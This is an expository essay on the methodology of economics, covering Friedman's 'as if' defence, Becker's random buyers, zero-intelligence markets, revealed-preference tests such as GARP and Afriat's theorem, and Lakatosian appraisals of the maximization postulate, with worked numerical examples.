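Friedman also argued that a theory should be judged only on the kind of event it is designed to explain. He thought economists could predict the effect of a cigarette tax on prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the price. The same assumption would have failed badly under wartime price controls, and Friedman was sure that economists would have foreseen this. Costs rose while prices were fixed, so perfect competitors would have produced less, but cigarette output rose substantially.

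Melitz asked what rule economists could have used to tell which implications do not count, and found none in Friedman's essay. If they could identify those implications exactly, he argued, they could reword the theory to exclude them. Until they did, every failed implication should count against the theory. Hutchison had asked for much the same thing when he called for a list of what "other things equal" covers.

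### Looking under the hood

Hausman accepts, for the sake of argument, Friedman's aim that economists should want only correct predictions about markets. Even with that aim, he argues, it doesn't follow that such predictions are the only test of a theory or that its assumptions are irrelevant. He applies the same reasoning to a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably. By Friedman's reasoning, driving well would be the only test of the car, and nothing a mechanic found under the hood could matter.

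Judging a theory only by its predictions is like buying a used car on a road test alone, which covers only a few miles of the driving the buyer cares about. If she could test the car's whole future, she would have no reason to inspect its parts. Since she can't, an inspection can reveal problems, such as worn brakes, that a short drive would miss. Economists likewise have only some past predictions to go on and need future ones. Examining a theory's assumptions is most useful after the theory has failed or before it is put to a new use, and this will also matter for predicting how AI systems behave in unfamiliar settings.

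The mechanic needs judgment, because some faults are harmless. A broken air conditioner doesn't matter in Alaska. Similarly, theories of the grain market assume that grain is infinitely divisible, which is false but harmless. A long record of good service also makes inspection less urgent. But Hausman points out that economic statistics are harder to interpret than a road test, which makes inspecting a theory more urgent.

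He also rejects Friedman's limits on what counts as relevant evidence. If a theory implies that owners weigh marginal cost against marginal revenue, then it predicts what they will tell Lester about their decisions, just as it predicts next month's prices. Friedman came close to agreeing when he allowed that economists must sometimes judge a hypothesis before they can test it properly, and that surveys may help to explain failed predictions. Hausman finds these passages sensible but inconsistent with the rest of Friedman's argument.

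### Boland's defence and the dispute over instrumentalism

Hoyningen-Huene quotes Boland's 1979 claim that "every critic of Friedman's essay has been wrong." Boland argued that Friedman was an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories as tools for prediction and does not ask whether they are true, and that the essay is coherent when read that way.

This refutes the F-twist as a charge of bad logic. Samuelson and Nagel were right that true predictions do not establish true assumptions, but an instrumentalist is not trying to establish them. Caldwell answered in 1980 that science should also explain what causes what, an aim Boland could decline to adopt. Hausman's objection is harder for Boland to answer, because even someone who wants only accurate predictions needs to know whether a theory will predict well in new cases, and examining its assumptions is one way to find out.

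Scholars still dispute whether Friedman was an instrumentalist. Galbács (2019), in *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading*, says that he was and reports that Friedman approved of the label. Galbács compares him with Max Weber, whose simplified "ideal types" exaggerated real features of human conduct, such as its rationality. In Galbács's account, Friedman dropped the link to real features and used "as if" assumptions instead. Uskali Mäki and Kevin Hoover have read the essay as a realist work, concerned with real causes. They can cite Friedman's remark that science looks for "a more fundamental and relatively simple structure" beneath appearances.

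Hoyningen-Huene thinks this is the wrong question. Physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid while knowing that it consists of particles, and nobody concludes that they regard all of physics as a mere tool. He blames much of the confusion on Friedman's quotation marks. Friedman used the word "assumptions" 73 times, about half of them in quotation marks, without explaining what the marks meant. He didn't clear up the confusion later either, because he made it a policy not to reply to critics of the essay.

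The dispute over how to read Friedman matters less for the maximization postulate than its length suggests, because on either reading he rested the case for the postulate on what happens in markets. It is therefore important to know whether anything other than maximization would produce the same results.

### Becker's random buyers

Gary Becker, a Chicago colleague of Friedman's, showed in 1962 that buyers can follow the law of demand, on average buying more of a good when its price falls, without maximizing anything. Suppose each of many buyers has £100 to divide between tea, at £10 a packet, and everything else. None of them ranks the possible combinations by preference. Each picks a point at random on the budget line, the set of combinations that cost exactly £100, with every point equally likely. A buyer might then end up with any quantity of tea from 0 to 10 packets, and the average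 is 5. If the price halves to £5, the range becomes 0 to 20 packets and the average rises to 10.

The average purchase is also exactly what a shopper would choose if she maximized x × y, where x is the number of packets of tea she buys and y is the money she has left for other things. At £10 a packet, 5 packets leave her £50 and score 250, while 4 or 6 packets score 240.

| Price of tea | Most that £100 buys | Average for random buyers | Choice of the buyer who maximizes x × y |
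|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| £5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

An economist who saw only the averages would find that they fit the maximization postulate perfectly. Becker concluded that the slope of demand curves supports treating people "as if irrational" just as well as "as if rational".

Buyers in this example must spend all their money, but *Gary Becker's emergent rational agents* (2015), a blog post, points out that this requirement, which may look like a trace of rationality, becomes unnecessary when there are many goods. If buyers choose at random among all the combinations they can afford, including those that leave money unspent, they spend on average two-thirds of their budget when there are two goods. With fifty goods the average rises to 50/51, or about 98 per cent, because nearly all the affordable combinations cost close to the full budget.

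Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner's objection at the time that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because Becker's buyers take prices as given. The model explains how purchases change once tea has become cheaper, but someone had to lower the price, presumably a grocer who had a reason to do so. This is a real gap, because random buyers account for the slope of the demand curve but not for how market prices form.

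### Traders with zero intelligence

Thirty-one years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets with computer traders that named prices at random, without remembering, learning or seeking profit. The markets were double auctions, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a value, the most that a unit was worth to that buyer, and each seller had a cost. Gode and Sunder ran one version without constraints and another in which buyers could not bid above their values and sellers could not ask less than their costs.

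Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders actually achieve. If three buyers value a teapot at £10, £8 and £3, and three sellers have costs of £2, £5 and £11, the total gain is largest when the £10 and £8 buyers buy from the £2 and £5 sellers. That gain is £18 − £7 = £11. If all six trade, as unconstrained traders may, the total gain is £21 − £18 = £3, and efficiency is 27 per cent. The rule against trading at a loss prevents all six from trading, because no buyer values a teapot at £11 or more. It does not guarantee the largest gain, since the £3 buyer might still buy from the £2 seller and leave the £10 or £8 buyer without a teapot.

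Across Gode and Sunder's five markets, the unconstrained traders achieved about 78 per cent of the possible gains on average. The constrained traders, who were no more intelligent, achieved about 99 per cent, and human traders achieved about 98 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency of the double auction comes mostly from its rules, not from the traders' intelligence or motives.

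Later work has qualified this. In the original simulation, every trade cancelled all the standing bids and asks, so everyone drew new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that feature and finds that banning trades at a loss is then no longer enough for efficiency, and that traders who learn do much better than traders who don't. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, likewise holds that some market outcomes are sensitive to how clever the traders are, though others are not.

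Models of random trading can also match real data. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, modelled orders arriving at random and tested the model on eleven London Stock Exchange stocks. The model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

Some of the best-known successes of the maximization postulate are therefore poor evidence for it, although this does not show that people choose at random. Suppose an economist thinks maximization is three times as likely as random choice, and then learns that people bought more tea when its price fell. Both hypotheses predicted this with near certainty, so the odds should stay at three to one, even after a thousand more markets show the same result.

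Friedman recognized that any finite set of facts fits infinitely many hypotheses, and he proposed choosing among those that fit equally well by their simplicity and fruitfulness. He defined a theory as simpler the less one has to know to make a prediction with it. Random choice is simpler by this definition, because it predicts the direction of demand without any information about tastes. Maximization is arguably more fruitful, because economists can apply it to questions on which random choice gives no answer or a bad one.

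Some market data can separate the two. Becker's random buyers always spend half their money on tea, whatever it costs, so they buy twice as much when the price halves. Households buy nowhere near twice as much salt when its price halves. But an economist who predicts only the direction of a change, as Machlup recommended, will never use this difference.

The difference is clearest in one person's choices. If tea costs £10 on two Mondays, a random buyer may take three packets on the first and eight on the second, while a buyer with a fixed ranking and no ties takes the same number both times. An economist would most need to see this difference, but adding up the purchases of thousands of buyers hides it.

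## Tests on the recorded choices of people and animals

To test whether a person's choices fit a fixed ranking, an economist needs a record of what that person bought and what else she could have afforded. In a paper of February 1938, the year of Hutchison's book, Paul Samuelson proposed building the whole theory of demand on such records.

Samuelson started from a position close to Hutchison's. He wrote that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, it could explain behaviour only in a circular sense. Many economists had fallen back on claims such as Hicks's law of increasing rate of substitution, to which Samuelson thought the same criticism applied. If nobody can know by introspection how utility behaves, many people will deny that anyone can know rates of substitution that way either. The remaining reason to believe the law was that it led to plausible demand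 functions, which economists had wanted the law to explain.

Samuelson started from purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. The theory requires that she never reveal the opposite preference, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) trace the later work in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of several baskets in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a version that applies to a finite list of purchases, as all real data are finite. Hal Varian later named it the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.

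### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A shopper has £10 a day to spend on tea and coffee, and their prices change overnight.

| | Tea | Coffee | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | £10 | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | £10 | £8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket of 4 tea and 2 coffee for £8 and spent the other £2 on one more packet of coffee. If she maximizes utility, she ranks the basket she chose, 2 tea and 4 coffee, at least as high as 4 tea and 3 coffee. If she also prefers more to less, she ranks 4 tea and 3 coffee above 4 tea and 2 coffee, so u(2,4) > u(4,2). On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for £8 and added a packet of tea, so the same reasoning gives u(4,2) > u(2,4), and no utility function satisfies both inequalities.

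In general, the shopper buys basket xₜ on occasion t at prices pₜ, and any basket x would cost pₜ·x at those prices. Her choice reveals that she prefers xₜ to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and that she strictly prefers it if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ. GARP prohibits cycles in which she reveals a preference for each basket over the next and for the last over the first, with at least one preference strict. The shopper's cycle has two baskets, but GARP also prohibits longer cycles.

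According to Afriat's theorem, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) prove in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function rationalizes it. The argument about Monday and Tuesday shows why a maximizer must satisfy GARP. The converse, which is more surprising, means that GARP covers everything maximization implies for such a record, so a shopper who passes cannot fail any other test of maximization on the same purchases.

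The proof includes a recipe for the utility function. Suppose that the shopper had instead bought 4 tea and 3 coffee on Monday, and 3 tea and 4 coffee on Tuesday. Each basket costs £10 on its own day and would have cost £11 on the other, so her choices satisfy GARP. The recipe requires a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each day such that, for every pair of days,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

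Setting every uₜ to 10 and every λₜ to 1 satisfies the inequality, which then only requires 10 ≤ 11. The utility of any basket x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across the days. Here that is the smaller of (tea + 2 × coffee) and (2 × tea + coffee). The first expression is the cost of a basket at Monday's prices, so no basket the shopper can afford on Monday has a utility above 10, and the one she buys has a utility of exactly 10. The same is true of the second expression on Tuesday.

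The theorem also requires the assumption that the shopper prefers more to less, or the slightly weaker assumption that every basket has another close to it that she likes better. Otherwise, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function would rationalize every possible record. If u = 1 for all baskets, she is indifferent between them, and whatever she buys is as good as anything else she could afford. The economist has to rule this out by assumption because purchases alone cannot.

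The economist also has to decide in advance that tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday are the same good. If utility may depend on the day, the violation in the table disappears. For example, if the shopper's utility is tea × coffee⁴ on Mondays and tea⁴ × coffee on Tuesdays, she does best to spend £2 on tea and £8 on coffee on Monday, which buys 2 tea and 4 coffee, and to do the reverse on Tuesday. As with the earlier ranking of drink-and-day pairs, only her purchases on a later Monday or Tuesday could contradict these preferences.

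### How far choices are from consistency

GARP is pass or fail, so a tiny violation counts as much as a large one. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. The economist picks a number e between 0 and 1 and treats the chosen basket as preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the person spent. The CCEI is the highest e at which the violations disappear. In the table, the shopper spent £10 each day, and the basket she rejected would have cost £8. For any e above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other, so her CCEI is 0.8. One can read this as waste of up to 20 per cent of her budget, since each day she could have spent £2 less on a basket that her other choice showed she liked at least as much.

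A trader could collect that money. On Monday he could buy 4 tea and 2 coffee for £8, swap them for the shopper's 2 tea and 4 coffee, and sell her old basket for £10. Her choice on Tuesday suggests she would accept the swap. The reverse trade on Tuesday would earn him another £2. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a money pump index based on this idea, which here would be £4 out of £20.

The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*. The money pump index avoids this flaw. If both drinks had cost £1 on Tuesday and the shopper had spent £6 on 4 tea and 2 coffee, Monday's basket would also have cost exactly £6. The choices would still violate GARP, but the slightest reduction in e would remove Tuesday's comparison, so the CCEI would equal 1, indicating no waste.

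### Hospital patients, rats and children

Raymond Battalio and colleagues published an early experiment in 1973, conducted in the token economy of a psychiatric hospital, where patients earned tokens and spent them at a commissary. The experimenters made large, periodic price changes and recorded what individual women bought. According to Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, between 5 and 50 per cent of the patients violated GARP, depending on how one allows for recording errors.

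That range is so wide because a clerk who writes down three packets instead of two can create or hide a violation. The share of patients who count as maximizers therefore depends heavily on an auxiliary assumption about the clerks' accuracy. The patients also made their choices at different times, so their tastes could have changed in between.

John Kagel, Battalio and colleagues tested rats and pigeons that got food by pushing levers. The number of pushes allowed was an animal's income, and the amount of food per push set the price. The experimenters kept each budget for about two weeks, until consumption had settled, before changing it. In one typical test, they raised the relative price of a food but adjusted income so that the animal could still just afford its old diet. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons then ate less of the food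 whose relative price had risen.

An example shows why a maximizer should do this. A rat has 120 pushes, each push on either lever delivers one portion, and the rat takes 60 portions from each. The left lever then begins to require two pushes per portion, and the experimenter raises the allowance to 180, which is just enough for the old diet. Suppose the rat now took 70 portions from the left and 40 from the right. That diet would originally have required only 110 of its 120 pushes, and the rat chose something else. A rat with a fixed ranking that prefers more food to less would not switch to it now, when the old diet is still available. This version of the law of demand, with adjusted income, therefore follows from the postulate, unlike the ordinary version, which the bread-buying family broke while maximizing.

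But the test is easy to pass. A rat that divided its pushes equally between the levers, regardless of what came out, would make 90 pushes on the left and get 45 portions instead of 60. It would pass for the same reason as Becker's random buyers. Harbaugh and colleagues also consider the animal tests much less rigorous than those on people.

Their own experiment, published in 2001, tested 31 second-graders aged about seven, 42 sixth-graders aged about eleven, and 55 undergraduates. Each participant received a packet of eleven pages, each listing between three and seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice, and circled the combination they liked best on each page. They had thirty seconds for each page, then fifteen more on a second pass to make changes. The experimenters then drew one page, gave each participant a last chance to switch, and handed over the combination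 they had chosen.

Because any page might be the one that counted, the participants had a reason to answer every page truthfully. The choices took only about nine minutes, so an economist who attributes a violation to changing tastes must assume that a child's liking for chips and juice changed in that time.

| | Average violations | Average CCEI | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age about 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
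| Age about 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Harbaugh and colleagues drew the random choices in the table in proportion to how often real participants picked each combination, which makes them a harder standard to beat. When every combination on a page was equally likely, the simulated choosers did worse, with 8.9 violations and a CCEI of 0.65.

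Most of the seven-year-olds therefore broke the postulate in its strict form, although their choices were much more consistent than random choices would have been. Eleven-year-olds did about as well as undergraduates. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26 per cent of second-graders can choose rationally, because children who passed this test might fail a harder one.

### Test power

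Passing a GARP test is informative only if the person could easily have failed it. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this, the test's power, as the probability that one of Becker's random buyers, who picks a random point on each budget line, violates GARP.

The test with the two days of tea and coffee has little power. If the shop sells fractions of a packet, a random buyer violates GARP only when her Monday basket would have cost less than £10 on Tuesday and her Tuesday basket would have been affordable on Monday. The first condition requires her to buy fewer than 3⅓ packets of tea on Monday, out of a possible 10, which happens a third of the time. The second condition is also met a third of the time. The chance of both is 1/9, so the test's power is about 11 per cent. A pass rate of 89 per cent among real shoppers would therefore be no better than chance.

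If the shopper had £30 on Tuesday instead of £10, the power would be zero. Any basket that cost her the full £30 on Tuesday would have been too expensive on Monday, so no pair of choices could conflict. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that tests on ordinary household spending tend to have low power because prices vary little and the records lump many goods together. A high pass rate in such data may mean only that the households had little opportunity to fail the test.

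Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure that takes this into account, called predictive success:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power).

A score near 0 means that people did about as well as random buyers, and a score near 1 means that nearly everyone passed a test that random buyers nearly always fail. A 90 per cent pass rate on the two-day test would score only 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01. With the simulated choices in the table as the benchmark, the seven-year-olds score higher, at 0.26 − 0.02 = 0.24, although far fewer of them passed, and the undergraduates score 0.63. Popper argued that a law has more content the more it prohibits, and the score applies that idea to a particular set of budgets.

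Pass rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a study by James Andreoni and John Miller in which 142 students divided money between themselves and another person under eight budgets, and only 9 per cent violated GARP. Reinhard Sippel had 42 students choose among eight goods under ten budgets, and 24 failed. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev 2026) describes a portfolio experiment with three goods and fifty budgets in which only 20 of 154 people passed. Their average CCEI was 0.87, however, so most violations were not very large.

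### Dutch households

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) asked members of a panel of Dutch households to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one 25 times. Each time, a computer drew a new budget line at random, which changed both how much a person could have and how many blue tokens they had to give up for each red one.

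In a conference talk, Silverman (2015), one of Choi's co-authors, reported the scores of 1,182 participants. The average CCEI was 0.88 and the median 0.93. A quarter of the participants scored 0.998 or more, which means almost no waste, while the lowest tenth scored 0.676 or less. On average, people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent. Choi and colleagues also found that men scored higher than women.

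More consistent people were also richer. An increase of one standard deviation in the consistency score, about 0.14, was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after controlling for current income, education and family structure. Choi and colleagues found that the result changed little when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test. This is evidence that the scores are not just noise from an unfamiliar game, but it does not show that consistency makes people rich, since some unmeasured trait or circumstance could affect both.

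The use of the postulate has also changed. Choi and colleagues treat consistency with utility maximization as a measure of how well a person makes decisions. A low score therefore counts against the person's decisions rather than against the postulate. This resembles Hutchison's chemists, who could keep their law by declaring that a substance was not a gas. The difference is that the label "inconsistent" applies to only some people and has consequences that an economist can check, such as lower wealth.

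### An exact account of empirical content

Hutchison asked what the postulate excludes, and later economists have answered mathematically. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2014) defines the empirical content of a theory as the least restrictive theory that no observation could distinguish from it. This is what remains after removing every claim that data could never contradict.

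A shopper might always prefer the basket with more tea and use coffee only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if quantities can vary continuously, no numerical utility function can represent it. No finite list of her choices could reveal this, because some utility function will always fit the list. The claim that people have utility functions therefore has the same empirical content as the claim that they have consistent rankings. By Afriat's theorem, requiring the function to be continuous also adds nothing that a finite record of purchases could refute.

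Chambers and colleagues prove that a theory's testable content always consists of statements that certain observations never occur together. One example is that nobody ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but fails to rank x at least as high as z. GARP has this form too, since it rules out certain cycles. Mongin's answer to Boland also relied on a forbidden combination of this kind.

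Whether a theory can be refuted depends on what can be observed. Popper's "all swans are white" is refutable only if someone can record that a swan is not white. If records of choices can show that one basket of goods ranks at least as high as another, but never that it ranks lower, then indifference among all baskets is consistent with every record. In that case, the theory of consistent rankings has no empirical content.

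Two theories can also exclude more together than separately. The claim that a shopper buys the highest-ranked basket she can afford excludes no record of purchases on its own, because she may be indifferent between all baskets. The claim that she prefers more to less excludes none either, because she may prefer more and still buy at random. Together they exclude any record that violates GARP. Machlup's indirect tests work in much the same way. Chambers and colleagues show that combining theories excludes more only when at least one of them makes claims that are unfalsifiable on their own.

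Chambers and colleagues also apply the method to a theory that seems to allow anything, the idea that a person has several selves with different preferences. Suppose that three selves vote on drinks. One ranks juice over coffee over tea, another coffee over tea over juice, and the third tea over juice over coffee. The majority picks coffee over tea, juice over coffee, and tea over juice, and no single ranking fits all three choices. With no limit on the number of selves, voting can produce any pattern of choices between pairs. But if the number of selves and the voting rule are fixed in advance, they prove that observations could refute every claim of the theory.

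### What a pass and a failure show

When a shopper passes the test, at least one utility function would have led to the same purchases, though she need not have had it in mind. Andrews, who proposes similar tests for language models, stresses that many different functions can fit the same finite record.

Choices that pass the test can still support predictions. Suppose the shopper who bought 4 tea and 3 coffee on Monday, and 3 tea and 4 coffee on Tuesday, returns on Wednesday with £7, and both drinks now cost £1 a packet. If she spends it all on whole packets, she can buy anything from 0 to 7 packets of tea. Buying five or more would contradict Monday's choice, because she could have afforded that basket on Monday with money left over. Buying two or fewer would contradict Tuesday's choice in the same way. Only 3 or 4 packets are therefore consistent with GARP. She could buy either, because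 some of the functions that fit her earlier purchases favour tea and others favour coffee.

People can also pass a GARP test for reasons that have little to do with what they like. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory. In interviews afterwards, these participants said they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most of them chose combinations at one extreme, knowing that this would guarantee a pass. Their choices satisfied GARP, and they were still maximizing something, but it was closer to their reputation than to their enjoyment of the snacks. An economist who inferred a strong liking for potato chips from these choices would have been wrong.

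A failed test shows that the postulate, the description of the goods and the other assumptions cannot all be true. An economist who wants to keep the postulate can suggest that the participant's tastes changed, that someone recorded a purchase wrongly, or that the participant was tired and circled the wrong line. A child who has had enough juice may stop caring whether she gets more, and her indifference can look like inconsistency. Choi and colleagues observe that economists have long explained differences in choices by differences in preferences, constraints, information or beliefs.

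Experimenters can make most of these explanations less plausible. Harbaugh and colleagues used snacks that children would eat quickly, so that what they had at home would matter less, and gave them time to correct mistakes. The second-graders changed an average of two choices, and those who changed more ended up with fewer violations, which suggests that some of their inconsistency was carelessness. An economist could attribute the many violations that remained to unobserved changes in taste, but utility would then depend on which page of the packet the child was on, and no set of eleven choices could count against the postulate.

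The postulate can still be useful when people's choices violate it. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose model for forecasting series of numbers, and trained it further on 40,000 simulated consumers whose choices all satisfied GARP. They used it to forecast the choices of the 154 people in the portfolio experiment, 134 of whom violated GARP. The further training reduced the forecast error by 31 per cent for the next round and by 17 to 18 per cent over longer periods. Friedman would have welcomed a false assumption that improves predictions. However, Aguiar and Kashaev compared the model only with the same model before the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from learning that people respond to prices, as Becker's random buyers also do.

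## The historical record and the Lakatosian reading of maximization

An economist who wants to keep the maximization postulate after a failed GARP test has many possible replies. In a 1970 essay, Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of replies that a group of scientists gives over the years by whether it led to the discovery of anything new. He thought it was a mistake to judge any one reply by itself.

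### Hard cores and new predictions

Lakatos called such a series of theories a research programme. Mäki, in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, describes its parts. The theories all share a hard core of claims, and each surrounds it with its own protective belt of adjustable claims. A rule called the negative heuristic forbids revising the core. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to change the belt when a prediction fails.

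The grocer's sales stayed flat when she cut the price of tea from £4 to £3. An economist whose hard core includes maximization might suggest that customers are waiting because they expect a further cut. This explains the failure and also makes an untested prediction that sales should jump before Saturday if the grocer puts up a sign announcing that the price will return to £4 that day. Lakatos called a change to the protective belt theoretically progressive if it yields a new prediction, and empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. If the economist had said only that tastes must have changed that week, the change would have explained the old failure but predicted nothing. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if it depends on such changes.

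Lakatos parted from Popper on two points that suited economists. He thought all theories are "born refuted", so a failed prediction is normal, and he measured progress by successful new predictions. As Hands points out in *Reflection without Rules* (2001), Lakatos also separated appraisal from advice. A scientist may reasonably keep working in a degenerating programme, as long as she admits its record is poor.

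This complaint differs from Hutchison's. A tautology is irrefutable because of its form, whereas a hard core is irrefutable because its users have decided to blame other assumptions first, a decision they could reverse. Observations may still be able to contradict its claims, as they can Newton's laws. Hutchison saw chemists turning a law about gases into a definition, but Lakatos would have asked what they discovered while defending it. Boland's description of maximization as metaphysics is close to the idea of a hard core, but Boland offered no way to tell whether protecting the postulate had been worthwhile. Lakatos proposed judging this by historical evidence.

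### Latsis and the firm with one way out

Spiro Latsis, a student of Lakatos, first applied Lakatos's method to economics in *Situational determinism in economics* (1972). He organized a conference in Nafplion, Greece, in 1974 and edited the resulting volume, published in 1976. He argued that the theory of the firm rests on situational determinism, the idea that a firm's circumstances determine what it will do, so economists need not know how the people inside it make decisions.

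Some firms must maximize profit to survive, which Latsis called a single-exit situation. Suppose one of many small potteries selling identical teapots at £9 does best to make 50 a week, and only breaks even at that output after paying overheads of £122.50. If the owner makes 40 she loses £4.50 a week, and if she makes 60 she loses £5.50. An economist can predict an output of about 50 without knowing anything about her. But a pottery that faces its own demand curve can stay in business charging £8, £10 or £12, so its owner's choice depends partly on how she thinks.

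Latsis treated perfect competition and monopolistic competition, in which many firms sell slightly different products, as successive theories in one programme. Both assume that firms maximize profit, have perfect information and decide independently. He judged the programme degenerating because the second theory needed data that economists lacked to make any new predictions. For the pottery, they would need to know how strongly its sales respond to its price, which most of Hall and Hitch's businessmen had never estimated. Latsis preferred a rival programme, economic behaviouralism, which studied the psychology and organization of firms.

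Latsis's verdict has held up poorly, partly because of how he applied Lakatos's method and partly because of the method itself. Lakatos wanted scientists to compare programmes, but Mäki observes that Latsis measured the progress only of the one he was criticizing. The result of such a comparison also depended on when it was made. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, found that behaviouralism had not developed as Latsis expected, though an evolutionary programme had. By 2006 Mäki could point to a flourishing behavioural economics and to a revival of monopolistic competition, which economists had combined with increasing returns to explain patterns of trade and growth. Lakatos never said how long a programme may degenerate before scientists should abandon it, so an economist in 1972 could not have known whether this one would recover.

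### Weintraub's six propositions

E. Roy Weintraub's 1985 study examined general equilibrium theory, which concerns whether one set of prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. He listed six propositions as the hard core of the programme the theory belongs to. The left-hand column below paraphrases the list, which Hands reprints, and the right-hand column gives the kind of observation that would count against each proposition.

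| Hard-core proposition | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Economic agents exist | Nothing an economist is likely to meet |
| Agents have preferences over outcomes | People who are indifferent to everything |
| Each agent optimizes independently, within constraints | Choices that run in a circle, if the options are described in advance |
| Agents choose in markets that are linked | Prices in one market that never respond to events in another |
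| Agents know everything relevant | A baker surprised by rain |
| Outcomes are coordinated, so economists must discuss them as equilibria | Materials for 100 houses and buyers for 80 |

Most of the six propositions are therefore not tautological, and the fifth is false. In Weintraub's account, economists protect all six anyway. Their heuristics are to build theories in which agents optimize, to avoid theories that give irrational behaviour a role, and not to test the core.

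Weintraub thought it confused to ask whether general equilibrium theory is falsifiable. In his account, the mathematicians and economists who worked from the 1930s to 1971 to prove that an equilibrium exists were "hardening" the core by making the meaning of its propositions exact. He wanted that work judged as mathematics, and empirical tests kept for the applied theories in the belt, such as those of trade, education and the family. He concluded that the programme met both standards.

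Critics replied that the applied theories have little connection with the proofs. If economists could have built the theory of education without the existence theorems, its successes do not count in the theorems' favor. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg replied in 1986 with "Lakatosian Consolations for Economics". Mark Blaug, who had done more than anyone except Latsis to bring Lakatos into economics, regarded general equilibrium theory as the worst case of economists neglecting the facts. Hands thinks Weintraub's study hurt the reputation of Lakatos's method because those who had hoped it would supply tougher empirical standards saw the least empirical part of economics pass.

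### Becker's stable tastes

Although Becker's random buyers follow the law of demand without maximizing, he spent most of his career trying to explain as much as possible by maximization, including crime, marriage, schooling and addiction. In 1976 he described the heart of his approach as "maximizing behavior, market equilibrium, and stable preferences", used "relentlessly and unflinchingly".

Gary Becker assumed stable preferences to guard against the charge that economists can explain away any behaviour by supposing that tastes have changed. In a 1977 paper with George Stigler, he compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. If a woman gives up smoking, an economist who assumes stable tastes has to look for a change in prices, income, information or her past consumption, and other people can check most of these.

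Ostapiuk (2026), in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, judges the programme to be degenerating. He puts utility maximization, instrumental rationality and equilibrium in its hard core, and treats stable preferences as a negative heuristic. He describes how the protective belt absorbs objections. People give kidneys to strangers, but Becker let utility include the welfare of others. Students choose degrees that lead to badly paid work, but they may value something besides money, or may have chosen as well as they could with poor information. Ostapiuk also argues that Becker faces a dilemma. The assumption of stable preferences is false, because people's rankings of present and future pleasures shift as the moment of choice approaches, but without it an economist can only explain a choice after it has happened.

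The dilemma is real, but the evidence does not fully support the verdict. "Tautological" and "degenerating" are separate charges, and Ostapiuk infers the second largely from the first. Showing that a programme is degenerating requires examining its predictions and finding that they were old or false. For evidence about the predictions, he relies mainly on Blaug, who complained of "adhockery" and found many of Becker's implications "obvious, if not banal".

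The best reply on Becker's side comes from his and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, which Ostapiuk uses to make the approach look absurd. In this theory, smoking this year makes a person want to smoke more next year. A smoker who looks ahead should therefore cut down as soon as she hears that cigarettes will cost more next year, while one who lives from day to day will carry on until the price goes up. This prediction is not banal, and it does not follow from a theory of blind habit.

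In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported that cigarette sales in American states fitted the prediction. That would be empirical progress in Lakatos's sense, but Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in 2004 that the same statistical method, applied to similar data, makes milk look addictive. The theory of addiction made a new prediction, but economists still lack a convincing test of it.

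### Preference reversals

The history of one experimental finding shows in more detail how economists repair a theory. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people weigh chances and prizes differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. If so, experimenters should be able to design pairs of bets in which the same person chooses one and puts a higher price on the other.

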